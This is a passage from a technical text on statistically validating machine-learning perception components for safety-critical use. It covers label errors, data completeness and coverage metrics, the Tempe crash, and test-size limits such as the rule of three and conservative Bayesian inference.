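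Larson and Leach found a large channel effect in their scanned pages. About 92 per cent of the pages carry identification codes from the lawsuits. A classifier given only features of these codes sorted documents with 69 per cent accuracy, compared with about 6 per cent for guessing among 16 equally common types. When the researchers removed the codes, a leading model's accuracy fell by 11 percentage points. An ordinary test would not have revealed this, because the test pages come from the same archive and have the same codes.

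Developers with little data sometimes use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat this until each part has served as the test set. The average result helps them compare designs. They then usually train a final model on all the data, and ISO/IEC caution that the average only roughly approximates this model's performance. A component for a car therefore still needs a separate test set.

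### Errors in the ground truth

Every measure so far treats the label as the right answer. ISO/IEC call this answer the ground truth, and they recommend quantifying how well annotators agree on it, for example with Cohen's kappa. Kappa corrects the observed agreement *p*<sub>o</sub> for the agreement *p*<sub>e</sub> that chance alone would produce:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

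Suppose two annotators each mark 5 per cent of the images as showing a pedestrian and agree on 98 per cent of all images. They would agree on 90.5 per cent by chance, because both mark most images as having no pedestrian, so kappa is 0.79. Agreement is only indirect evidence of correctness, since two people can overlook the same pedestrian.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3 per cent of labels are wrong across ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. The estimated error rates range from 0.15 per cent for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12 per cent for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and the researchers selected some of the flagged examples for checking. Five online workers judged each selected example, and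 the workers rejected about half of the labels they saw. The estimated rates are lower bounds because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm had not flagged.

ImageNet is a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers commonly use its 50,000 validation images for testing. One estimate is that about 6 per cent of these images are labelled wrongly. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel all of them and found that about 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8 per cent of images that show no object from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images show objects from several classes, but the original labels allow only one class per image.

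The relabelling also has limits. The seven annotators were not experts on, for example, snake species, and they could see suggestions from AI models, which may have influenced them. They also had to decide which objects to label, and chose those that a viewer notices immediately. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared this relabelling with an earlier one by other people and found that the two agreed on whether the original label was right for 86 per cent of images. Under Guo's rules, the error rate of the original labels is 11.1 per cent according to one relabelling and 15.7 per cent according to the other, so chance alone would produce about 77 per cent agreement, and kappa is only about 0.4. People evidently agree much more about whether ImageNet contains many wrong labels than about which labels are wrong.

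Label errors are especially common among a model's apparent failures. Guo took the 1,892 ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong and found that 61 per cent of those with a clear verdict had a wrong label. Only 11 per cent were correctly labelled images of a single object. Developers who collect a detector's failures to make a harder test should therefore check the labels first, because most of those failures may be annotators' mistakes.

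Wrong labels can make a model look worse or better than it is. When Volkov and colleagues scored models against their new labels, accuracy rose by 5 to 6 percentage points for general-purpose models that process both images and text, but by at most 1.2 points for models trained on ImageNet's own labels. Part of any rise comes from a more lenient scoring rule that accepts any of an image's valid labels, but the difference between the two groups suggests that models trained on a dataset learn some of its labelling patterns and are marked correct for repeating them.

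Larson and Leach estimated that 10.5 per cent of the labels in the whole collection of scanned documents were wrong, ranging from 1.5 per cent for résumés to 31.3 per cent for letters. The collection's creators had published no definitions of the 16 document types, so Larson and Leach wrote their own, and some of these errors may reflect a difference in definitions. The best published accuracy is 98.8 per cent. If the test set has the same share of wrong labels as the collection, a model with that score must have reproduced nearly nine tenths of the wrong labels, and its true accuracy could be at most 90.7 per cent.

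For object detection, the main problem is missing labels. Penquitt and colleagues relabelled KITTI, a set of street scenes for autonomous-driving research, and found 22,710 objects without a box, compared with 39,597 boxes in the original. Most were small, unclear or in areas that the original creators had deliberately excluded. Only 961 were objects at least 40 pixels high on which annotators largely agreed. The same group's earlier *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) examined KITTI's pedestrian annotations and found at least 18 per cent missing or inaccurate. Its semi-automatic detection method missed up to 66 per cent of these errors.

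These omissions have a large effect on scores. YOLOv8-L, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, had an average precision of 74.7 per cent on those labels but 26.7 per cent on the new ones. The score of Grounding DINO, a general detector not tuned to KITTI, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 per cent, probably because some of its apparent false alarms were real objects. Penquitt and colleagues describe the ranking of detectors as largely stable across their four datasets. That matches the results on the two datasets of everyday scenes, but on KITTI, Grounding DINO moved from fourth place to first.

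Evidence from other tasks is also mixed. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels of the image sets ImageNet and CIFAR-10 did not change the ranking of models, although they calculated that a moderately higher share of wrong labels would reverse some comparisons. For software that translates questions into database queries, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports only a weak correlation between rankings before and after correction, so developers cannot assume that label errors affect all candidates equally.

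A safety requirement usually concerns the score itself, so a stable ranking would be of little help anyway. Suppose the developers of the pedestrian component review its 95 false alarms and find that 40 show real pedestrians whom the annotators overlooked. After correction, precision rises from 82.6 to 89.9 per cent and recall from 90 to 90.7 per cent. But the 9,405 images counted as correct rejections may also contain overlooked pedestrians. If 40 of them do, the component has missed those pedestrians too, and its true recall is 490 out of 580, or 84.5 per cent. Reviewing only the apparent errors can therefore make a component look better than it is, so developers should also check a sample of the images on which it agrees with the labels.

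Label quality also limits how strict a requirement a test can verify. If 1 per cent of the images labelled as showing a pedestrian actually show none, a perfect detector will appear to miss 1 per cent of pedestrians. Such a test set cannot confirm a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, however many images it contains, until someone corrects the labels.

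## Completeness of functions, data and detections

Engineers use "completeness" for several properties of a learned component, and a component can have one of them without the others.

- Functional completeness is about whether the component's tasks and output classes cover what the specification and the users require.
- Data completeness is about whether the data contain the cases that the intended use requires, such as every kind of street, light and weather in the operational design domain.
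- Completeness of detection is about whether the component finds everything present in a scene, which is recall under another name.

A detector with high recall can still miss objects in many scenes. If it finds 90 per cent of pedestrians and its misses are independent, it will find everyone in a group of five only 59 per cent of the time. Recall is also measured only on the objects that annotators labelled, in the classes that the developers chose, so it does not show whether the developers left out a class or whether the test data lack a type of street.

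### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, 380 feet (116 metres) from the nearest crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) when its sensors first detected her, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

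| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
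| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class. A vehicle's goal was generally to follow its lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Each time the pedestrian's classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, and with them the record of her movement across the road. By the time it predicted a collision, the car could no longer steer around her. The design relied on the human operator to take over, but the operator was looking away from the road.

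The software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) quotes a blunter statement from the investigation, that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the NTSB's more precise accident report, the software might still have predicted a crossing from a person's velocity if it had continually classified that person as a pedestrian. Correct classification might therefore have helped in Tempe, and the missing goal was not necessarily decisive.

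The wrong classifications were accuracy errors, and a test with enough labelled images of people pushing bicycles could have revealed them. The missing goal was a gap in the functions. Suppose a test set shows 1,000 people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the classifier labels all of them as pedestrians. Its accuracy is 100 per cent, but the software that predicts paths still has no crossing goal for any of them. The label "pedestrian" is correct wherever the person crosses, so a larger test set or a better classifier would not expose the problem. A test of the predicted paths could expose it, but only if someone had thought to include people crossing away from a crosswalk.

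The same applies to gaps in the classes. An annotator who labels a woman pushing a bicycle has to choose between "pedestrian" and "bicyclist", and the classifier counts as correct if it makes the same choice. If the car needs to treat her differently from both, no accuracy figure calculated from those labels will reveal the missing class.

The ISO/IEC formula for functional completeness would not reveal the gap either if the specification left out pedestrians crossing between crosswalks. To find it, engineers have to compare the specification with the place where the car will drive. In Tempe, the city had put up four signs on the median telling pedestrians not to cross there, so it was foreseeable that someone would try.

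### What the data standards measure

ISO/IEC 25012 (ISO/IEC, 2008) is a general quality model for data stored in a structured format. One of its 15 characteristics is completeness, the degree to which the data about an entity have values for all expected attributes and related entity instances in a specific context of use. For a pedestrian image, the expected attributes might be the time, the weather and a label, and the related instances might be the individual people in the picture.

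*Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a report from the European standards organisation ETSI, gives the example of a pump's log with five records of five required values each. Three of the 25 values are missing, so the dataset is 88 per cent complete. A stricter measure counts only the records with no missing values. The three missing values are in different records, so two of the five records are complete, or 40 per cent.

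Neither figure shows whether the log includes the conditions in which the pump is likely to fail. ETSI have a separate measure for this, called coverage, which is the share of a defined target that appears in the data. A sales dataset with records from 8 of a country's 10 regions has 80 per cent coverage, even if every record is full. (ETSI attribute one definition of coverage to ISO/IEC 25012, but coverage is not among that standard's 15 characteristics.)

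ISO/IEC 5259-2 adapts the older model to machine learning. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024) keeps completeness and adds balance, diversity and representativeness as separate characteristics. The standard has five measures of completeness, which Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, tried to turn into working software:

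- Value completeness is the share of all cells in a table that contain a value.
- Feature completeness is the same share for a single column.
- Record completeness is the share of rows with nothing missing.
- Label completeness is the share of samples that have a label.
- Value occurrence completeness compares how often each value occurs with how often it should occur.

A set of images taken entirely on sunny afternoons could score 1 on the first four measures. Value occurrence completeness could reveal the problem, but only if someone had decided how many night images to expect. If the developers expected 2,000 and collected 500, the score for that value would be 0.25.

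Jung and colleagues had their software learn the expected numbers from clean reference data. They tested it on a 1,000-row table of hospital data, taking the numbers from four fifths of the rows and scoring the rest. Value occurrence completeness was only 0.84 before they introduced any errors, because the frequencies of values differed between parts of the table. A score below 1 can therefore reflect ordinary variation. They also found that the ISO/IEC measures are hardly used in practice, because the standards do not specify how to implement them.

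Their software counts a value as missing only when its cell is empty. This works for a pump log but not for the unlabelled objects that Penquitt and colleagues found in street scenes, because an annotator who overlooks a pedestrian leaves a shorter list of boxes, not an empty cell.

### Complete data and representative data

A dataset is representative if its proportions match those of the target population, which the final draft of ISO/IEC 5259-2 defines as the population "to which inferences are to be made". For the pedestrian component, the target population would be the people the car will encounter on the streets where it drives. Jung and colleagues classify the standard's representativeness ratio as impossible to automate, because it requires expert judgement.

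Data can be representative without being complete. If 1 in 20,000 pedestrians is a wheelchair user at night, a random sample of 10,000 pedestrians has a 61 per cent chance of containing none. A sample without any would still be representative of pedestrians in general, but it would provide no evidence about this group.

Data can also be complete without being representative. Suppose developers test a detector on equal numbers of five types of pedestrian, including wheelchair users. The detector misses 30 per cent of wheelchair users and 2 per cent of everyone else, so its overall miss rate is 7.6 per cent. If wheelchair users make up 1 in 200 pedestrians on the streets, the miss rate there will be about 2.1 per cent. The balanced set is better for discovering the weakness, but its overall miss rate is a poor estimate of the rate on the streets. Developers can report the miss rate for each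 type and, if they know the proportions of each type on the streets, weight those rates to estimate the overall rate there.

The terms vary between fields. *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (2024) treats coverage as part of representativeness, whereas ETSI measures it separately. A contract that requires only "representative" data therefore might or might not cover rare cases. The EU's AI Act requires data for high-risk systems to be sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, complete. A proposed aviation data standard in *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) would require developers to justify any difference between the dataset and operation.

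### Counting combinations of conditions

To measure how well data cover an operational design domain, developers first have to divide the domain into conditions they can count. They might use five factors for the pedestrian component:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | day, dusk, night |
| Weather | clear, cloudy, drizzle, light rain |
| Road type | residential street, main road, junction |
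| Distance | under 10 m, 10 to 20 m, 20 to 40 m, over 40 m |
| Pedestrian type | adult on foot, child, wheelchair user, person with a pram, person pushing a bicycle |

Choosing one value for each factor gives 3 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 720 combinations. Collecting enough images of all 720 would be expensive, and each extra factor would multiply the number of combinations again.

Developers can instead check pairs of values, such as night with a wheelchair user, or drizzle with a junction. Light and weather form 3 × 4 = 12 pairs, light and road type form 9, and the ten combinations of two factors give 143 pairs in total. Each image shows ten of these pairs, so a well-chosen set of 20 images can include all 143. A smaller set cannot, because distance and pedestrian type alone form 20 pairs and each image shows one of them.

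This approach comes from combinatorial testing of conventional software. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have studied it for many years, on the basis that most software failures depend on only a few input values occurring together. *Combinatorial coverage* is the share of possible combinations that appear in a dataset. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it for combinations of *t* values as

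CC<sub>t</sub>(*D*) = |*D*<sub>t</sub>| / |*U*<sub>t</sub>|

where *D*<sub>t</sub> is the set of combinations that appear in the data and *U*<sub>t</sub> is the set of all valid ones. The word "valid" requires some care. Snow at 35 °C is impossible, and developers can reasonably leave it out, but they can also raise the score by declaring a rare combination invalid.

The result depends on the choice of *t*. Suppose a dataset includes every possible combination except those with a wheelchair user at night:

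| Values per combination | Possible combinations | Present in the data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 | 100% |
| 2 | 143 | 142 | 99.3% |
| 3 | 533 | 522 | 97.9% |
| 4 | 984 | 944 | 95.9% |
| 5 | 720 | 672 | 93.3% |

The gap is the same in every row. Checking single values does not reveal it, because the dataset has plenty of night images and wheelchair users. Checking pairs of values does reveal it. However, 99.3 per cent coverage of pairs looks reassuring, so the list of missing combinations is more useful than the percentage.

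Developers may also want to compare two datasets. *Set difference combinatorial coverage* is the share of combinations in one dataset that do not appear in another:

SDCC<sub>t</sub>(*T*, *S*) = |*T*<sub>t</sub> \ *S*<sub>t</sub>| / |*T*<sub>t</sub>|

Here *T*<sub>t</sub> \ *S*<sub>t</sub> means the combinations in *T* that are absent from *S*. If trial drives encounter 130 pairs of conditions and 13 of them never appear in the training data, the result is 0.1. A result of 0 means the training data include every pair the drives encountered, and 1 means they include none of them. Lower values are better, unlike with ordinary coverage.

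Some evidence links these measures to model performance. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites earlier work in which a dataset with greater coverage led to a better-performing model. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) tries to predict classification errors from coverage. As the title indicates, coverage of the original features predicts errors less well than coverage measured after metric learning, which transforms the data so that similar samples lie closer together.

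Coverage also does not depend on the component's answers, so a detector could miss every pedestrian in a test set with 100 per cent coverage. A single image is enough to cover a pair, so a covered pair may still have too few images to estimate its miss rate. The 20-image set has only four wheelchair users. It includes at most 200 of the 533 combinations of three values, so it could easily miss a failure that occurs only with night, drizzle and a wheelchair user together.

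Pass rates need similar caution. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) warns of errors in statistics calculated from a combinatorial selection of test cases and compares such selections with random sampling for an object detector. One source of error is that a selection that covers all pairs with few images gives rare conditions far more weight than they have on the road, as in the balanced set of pedestrians above.

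### Neuron coverage

Researchers have also tried to measure coverage inside the network. Programmers who test conventional software often check statement coverage, the share of program statements that the tests run. Statement coverage is of little use for a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same lines of code with different numbers. A network is made up of many small units called neurons, each of which outputs a number. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input.

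Neuron coverage is attractive because nobody has to list weather types or label the images, but the scores are hard to interpret. Together, the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, covered 57.7 per cent of the neurons in one network, and 76.4 and 83.6 per cent in two others. Since the images were the same, the differences reflect the networks and not how complete the test set was. It is also unclear whether the uncovered neurons correspond to anything that a person could write.

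Many variants followed, and *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes several. One divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another checks whether the tests produce outputs outside the range seen in training.

The more important question is whether tests with higher coverage find more faults, and most experiments have found little evidence that they do. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives its conclusion in its title. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of subsets of test data with the number of faults each subset revealed, and concluded that coverage metrics "are not a good indicator of fault detection". One newer measure, based on how far a test input's neuron outputs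 lie from those of the training data, had no statistically significant correlation with faults for any dataset or model.

Coverage can also help create new tests, for example by altering images until more neurons respond. An earlier study found this less effective than gradient-based methods, which calculate the image changes most likely to cause an error. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison and confirmed the result. However, retraining with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that the coverage-guided tests found. The two approaches seem to find partly different defects, so coverage-guided testing may have some value alongside gradient-based methods.

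*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports a more favourable result. In every model examined, test sets that covered more of the network's "critical pathways" had a higher share of failed tests. This may help engineers locate the source of known failures. It is weaker evidence that coverage can show when testing is complete, because the method concentrates on selected pathways rather than the whole network.

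Researchers still disagree about what a coverage measure should do. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines Neural Coverage, a 2023 measure that had performed well in its creators' experiments. Neural Coverage avoids thresholds by measuring how widely neuron outputs vary and how they vary together. For a single neuron, it is the variance of the outputs. If two tests give outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the set still includes the original tests.

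The measure's creators had proposed ignoring any test that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the outputs of +5 and −5 come first, all four tests count and the score is 62.5. If +10 and −10 come first, the other two do not count and the score stays at 100. Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could lower the score by up to 10.42 per cent in their experiments. The measure also has no maximum, so developers cannot express it as a percentage or use it to decide when to stop testing. Kim and colleagues argue that a coverage measure should never fall when someone adds a test, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known upper limit.

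By these criteria, combinatorial coverage of listed conditions is a better measure than Neural Coverage. Kim and colleagues describe a method that combines combinatorial coverage with machine learning. One network compresses each input into a small number of learned features, and the evaluator then counts combinations of those features. The method's scores correlate strongly with fault detection. However, learned features may not correspond to anything with a name, so a missing combination may be harder to act on than "wheelchair user at night", which developers can photograph.

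### Conditions that nobody listed

A combinatorial test set is complete only "with respect to the partitioning", in the words of *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*. The score depends on the choice of factors and how each is divided into values. If the developers merged wheelchair users and people with prams into one type, the missing pair in the earlier example would disappear, because night images of prams would cover the merged type at night. Coverage of pairs would then rise to 100 per cent with no new images.

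A missing factor is harder to notice than a coarse one. Suppose a dataset includes all 143 pairs, so its coverage is 100 per cent, but everyone in it is using a marked crossing. After reading about Tempe, the developers add a sixth factor with two values, at a crossing and away from one. There are now 181 possible pairs and the dataset includes 162 of them, so its coverage falls to 89.5 per cent. The images are the same, but no calculation could have counted the other 19 pairs as missing until someone added the factor.

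## How much testing an accuracy claim needs

The pedestrian component found the person in 450 of the 500 test images that show one, so its measured recall is 90 per cent. Its recall on the road is unknown, and another 500 images from the same streets would probably give a slightly different figure. Developers need to know how far the measured figure could be from the true one, and how large a test must be to rule out an unacceptable miss rate.

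### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for an unknown rate. For a share *p̂* measured on *n* independent cases, the Wilson interval is

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. For 450 out of 500 the interval is 87 to 92 per cent. The "95 per cent" describes the method. If many teams each collected their own test set and calculated an interval, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true recall.

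The calculation uses only the 500 of the 10,000 test images that contain a pedestrian, and subgroups are smaller still. Suppose 50 of the 500 were taken at night and the component finds the person in 30 of them. Its measured recall at night is 60 per cent, with an interval of 46 to 72 per cent. On the other 450 images it finds 420 people, a recall of 93 per cent, with an interval of 91 to 95 per cent. Such a large gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the component does perform worse at night, but its true recall there could plausibly be below 50 per cent or above 70 per cent. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many images.

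The Clopper-Pearson interval is a more cautious alternative. It contains the true rate at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever that rate is, and is usually a little wider. For the night images it is 45 to 74 per cent.

Both methods assume that the cases are independent and come from the conditions in which the component will operate. Five hundred consecutive video frames of one person are closer to one case than to 500. Neither interval allows for wrong labels.

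### The rule of three

An earlier example required a detector to miss no more than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians. Suppose it finds all *n* pedestrians in a test. If its true miss rate were *p*, the probability of this result would be (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Developers can reject, with 95 per cent confidence, any *p* that makes this probability less than 0.05. The highest rate they cannot reject satisfies

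(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, or *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. To support a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, the detector has to find about 3,000 pedestrians without missing any. If it misses one, the test needs about 4,700 pedestrians, and if it misses two, about 6,300.

A detector can meet the requirement and still fail the test. With a true miss rate of 1 in 2,000, it has a 22 per cent chance of finding all 3,000 pedestrians. It would need a true miss rate of about 1 in 60,000 to pass 95 per cent of the time. Developers should therefore plan a larger test that allows some misses, with the permitted number set in advance.

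The same rule applies to operating time. Showing that a system fails dangerously less than once in ten million hours takes about 30 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. That is about 3,400 years of continuous driving for one car, or 3.4 years for 1,000 cars.

A limit per hour can also become a limit per demand, meaning each occasion on which the system needs the component's answer. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, take a formula from a technical specification for safety-related sensors:

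*P* > 1 − *L*/*D*

Here *P* is the required probability of a safe output, *L* the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour and *D* the number of demands per hour. For safety integrity level 3, they derive a permitted failure probability of 2.5 × 10<sup>−8</sup> per demand. By the rule of three, a test would need 120 million demands without a dangerous failure. The permitted failure probability is not directly comparable with the component's 10 per cent miss rate, because not every missed image is a dangerous failure.

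### Limits of statistical testing

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software with a permitted failure probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> in a ten-hour mission. Software that just met this limit would run for an average of 10<sup>10</sup> hours, or about 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years, and a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

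Testing faster than real time helps if demands are rare. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected test time for the same requirement when each test takes a tenth of a second. A system that receives ten inputs a second still needs 1.14 million years, but one that receives an input once a day needs 1.3 years, and once a month, 16 days. An emergency function that acts a few times a year might therefore be testable, but a detector that processes every video frame is not. Butler and Finelli also point out that someone has to determine whether each answer was right, which can take longer than running the test.

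Another possible shortcut, correcting each fault that testing reveals and extrapolating the improvement, can still take too long. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

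Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different calculation. For an observer with no prior opinion about a system that has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failure is

*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has a 50 per cent chance of running for another 1,000. An observer would have to see a billion hours without failure before expecting an even chance of another billion.

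Littlewood and Strigini do not consider such requirements pointless. At 10<sup>−9</sup> failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Since an aircraft has many critical systems, this requirement does not seem too strict.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about their study, reports that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles (440 million km) without a death to show a rate no worse than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This figure follows from the rule of three and is the easiest case. Measuring the rate to within about 20 per cent would require about 96 fatal crashes, or 8.8 billion miles at the same rate. Kalra and Paddock estimated that the distance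 needed ranges from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, which would have taken the fleets of 2016 tens or hundreds of years. They concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the lowest failure probability testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. They reject the reading of their earlier paper, often repeated in citations, that the limit is fixed at a figure such as 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per demand. Faster computers have made very large simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt is now whether the simulator and the program that judges the answers are correct. For a camera-based detector, a billion simulated pedestrians would provide little evidence about real ones if the simulator drew their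 clothing badly.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing to validate software at safety integrity level 4, but another part recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Prior evidence and conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a component before testing it. They may have results from an earlier version, a simulator or similar products. Bayesian inference expresses this evidence as a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete prior distribution, and the conclusion can depend heavily on the shape chosen.

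Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of prior belief, such as "we are 90 per cent confident that the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000". Many prior distributions fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion after the test.

Let *θ* be the prior confidence that the miss rate is at most *ε*, and let *p* be the highest acceptable rate, which is larger than *ε*. The least favourable distribution puts probability *θ* at exactly *ε* and the remaining probability just above *p*. After *n* pedestrians without a miss, the confidence that the detector meets the requirement is at least

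*θ*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> / (*θ*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>)

For *p* = 1 in 1,000 and *ε* = 1 in 10,000, reaching 95 per cent confidence takes the following tests:

| Prior confidence in 1 in 10,000 | Pedestrians to find without a miss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

With prior confidence of 90 per cent, the test needs just over a quarter of the 3,000 pedestrians that the rule of three requires. The last row shows the risk of relying on prior confidence. Anyone who starts with 95 per cent confidence needs no test, so the argument depends entirely on how good the prior evidence is.

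Even with this saving, testing for the rarest failures would take too long to be practical. If engineers were 90 per cent confident that dangerous failures occurred at most once in 100 million hours, they would still need 8.3 million hours, or about 950 years, without a dangerous failure to support a limit of one in ten million hours.

Good prior evidence is hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded on all *n* previous products. Starting from no opinion, the probability that it succeeds on the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 92 per cent after ten successes. But success means that the product actually achieved the required reliability, and few companies have the records to show this. The new product also has to be similar to the old ones.

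A 2011 paper suggests that good development practice is better evidence that software has no faults than that it fails at some particular low rate. This might help with a small conventional program, but it hardly helps with a pedestrian detector, because the developers already know that it makes mistakes.

### Weighting errors by expected use

To weight each subgroup's error rate by how common the subgroup is in use, developers need an operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of input. In the earlier example, the component misses 40 per cent of pedestrians at night and 6.7 per cent of the others. If 30 per cent of the pedestrians a car meets appear at night, the component's overall miss rate is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 6.7, or about 17 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the test set.

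Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, extend this calculation from two groups to many thousands of small cells. The probability of misclassifying the next input is

*λ* = Σ *Op*<sub>*i*</sub> *λ*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *Op*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that the input falls in cell *i* and *λ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the error rate in that cell. The method has four steps:

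1. Measure the smallest distance between two data points with different labels, and make the cells smaller than that.
2. Estimate the probability of each cell from how densely the data points lie around it.
3. Generate random inputs in each cell and count how many the model gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its probability and add the results.

The calculation relies on six assumptions: (1) inputs with different right answers are at least some minimum distance apart, and this distance can be found from the data; (2) the dataset matches the operational profile; (3) every cell has a single right answer; (4) the model does better than random guessing in every cell; (5) all inputs within a cell are equally likely; and (6) the estimates for different cells are independent.

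The method's most doubtful assumption is that the model's most common answer in a cell is correct when the cell has no labelled data. If the dataset has no wheelchair users at night and the model consistently misses them, the method will treat "no pedestrian" as correct. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption in regions where a model performs very poorly, and suggest that people label those regions.

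They tried the method on three sets of artificial points in a square, on MNIST and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Error on the test set | Estimated error in use |
|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | 8.0% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.4% |

If a test set matches the operational profile, its error rate estimates the error in use, so the two columns should roughly agree. In the sparse example they differ by a factor of nearly ten. The gap is much smaller for the dense data, so a likely reason is that most cells in the sparse example are empty, where the model's own answers are treated as correct. For the photographs, the estimate is far above the test error because the model often changes its answer when the pixels change slightly. The estimate assumes that all inputs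 in a cell are equally likely, so it may count altered images unlike any a camera would record.

The published upper limits on the error also need checking. For the main example, Zhao and colleagues give an upper limit of 0.4899 per cent with 97.5 per cent confidence. Their formula gives about 0.88 per cent with the variance they report. Either the column labelled variance contains standard deviations or the limit is too low.

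Dividing a real image space into cells is impossible because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) instead use a second neural network to compress each image into a few numbers. They estimate the operational profile from those numbers and test small regions around a random sample of images. This adds a seventh assumption, that the sampling of regions is the main source of uncertainty. They applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six objects, such as a pipe and an oil barrel, and to a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs.

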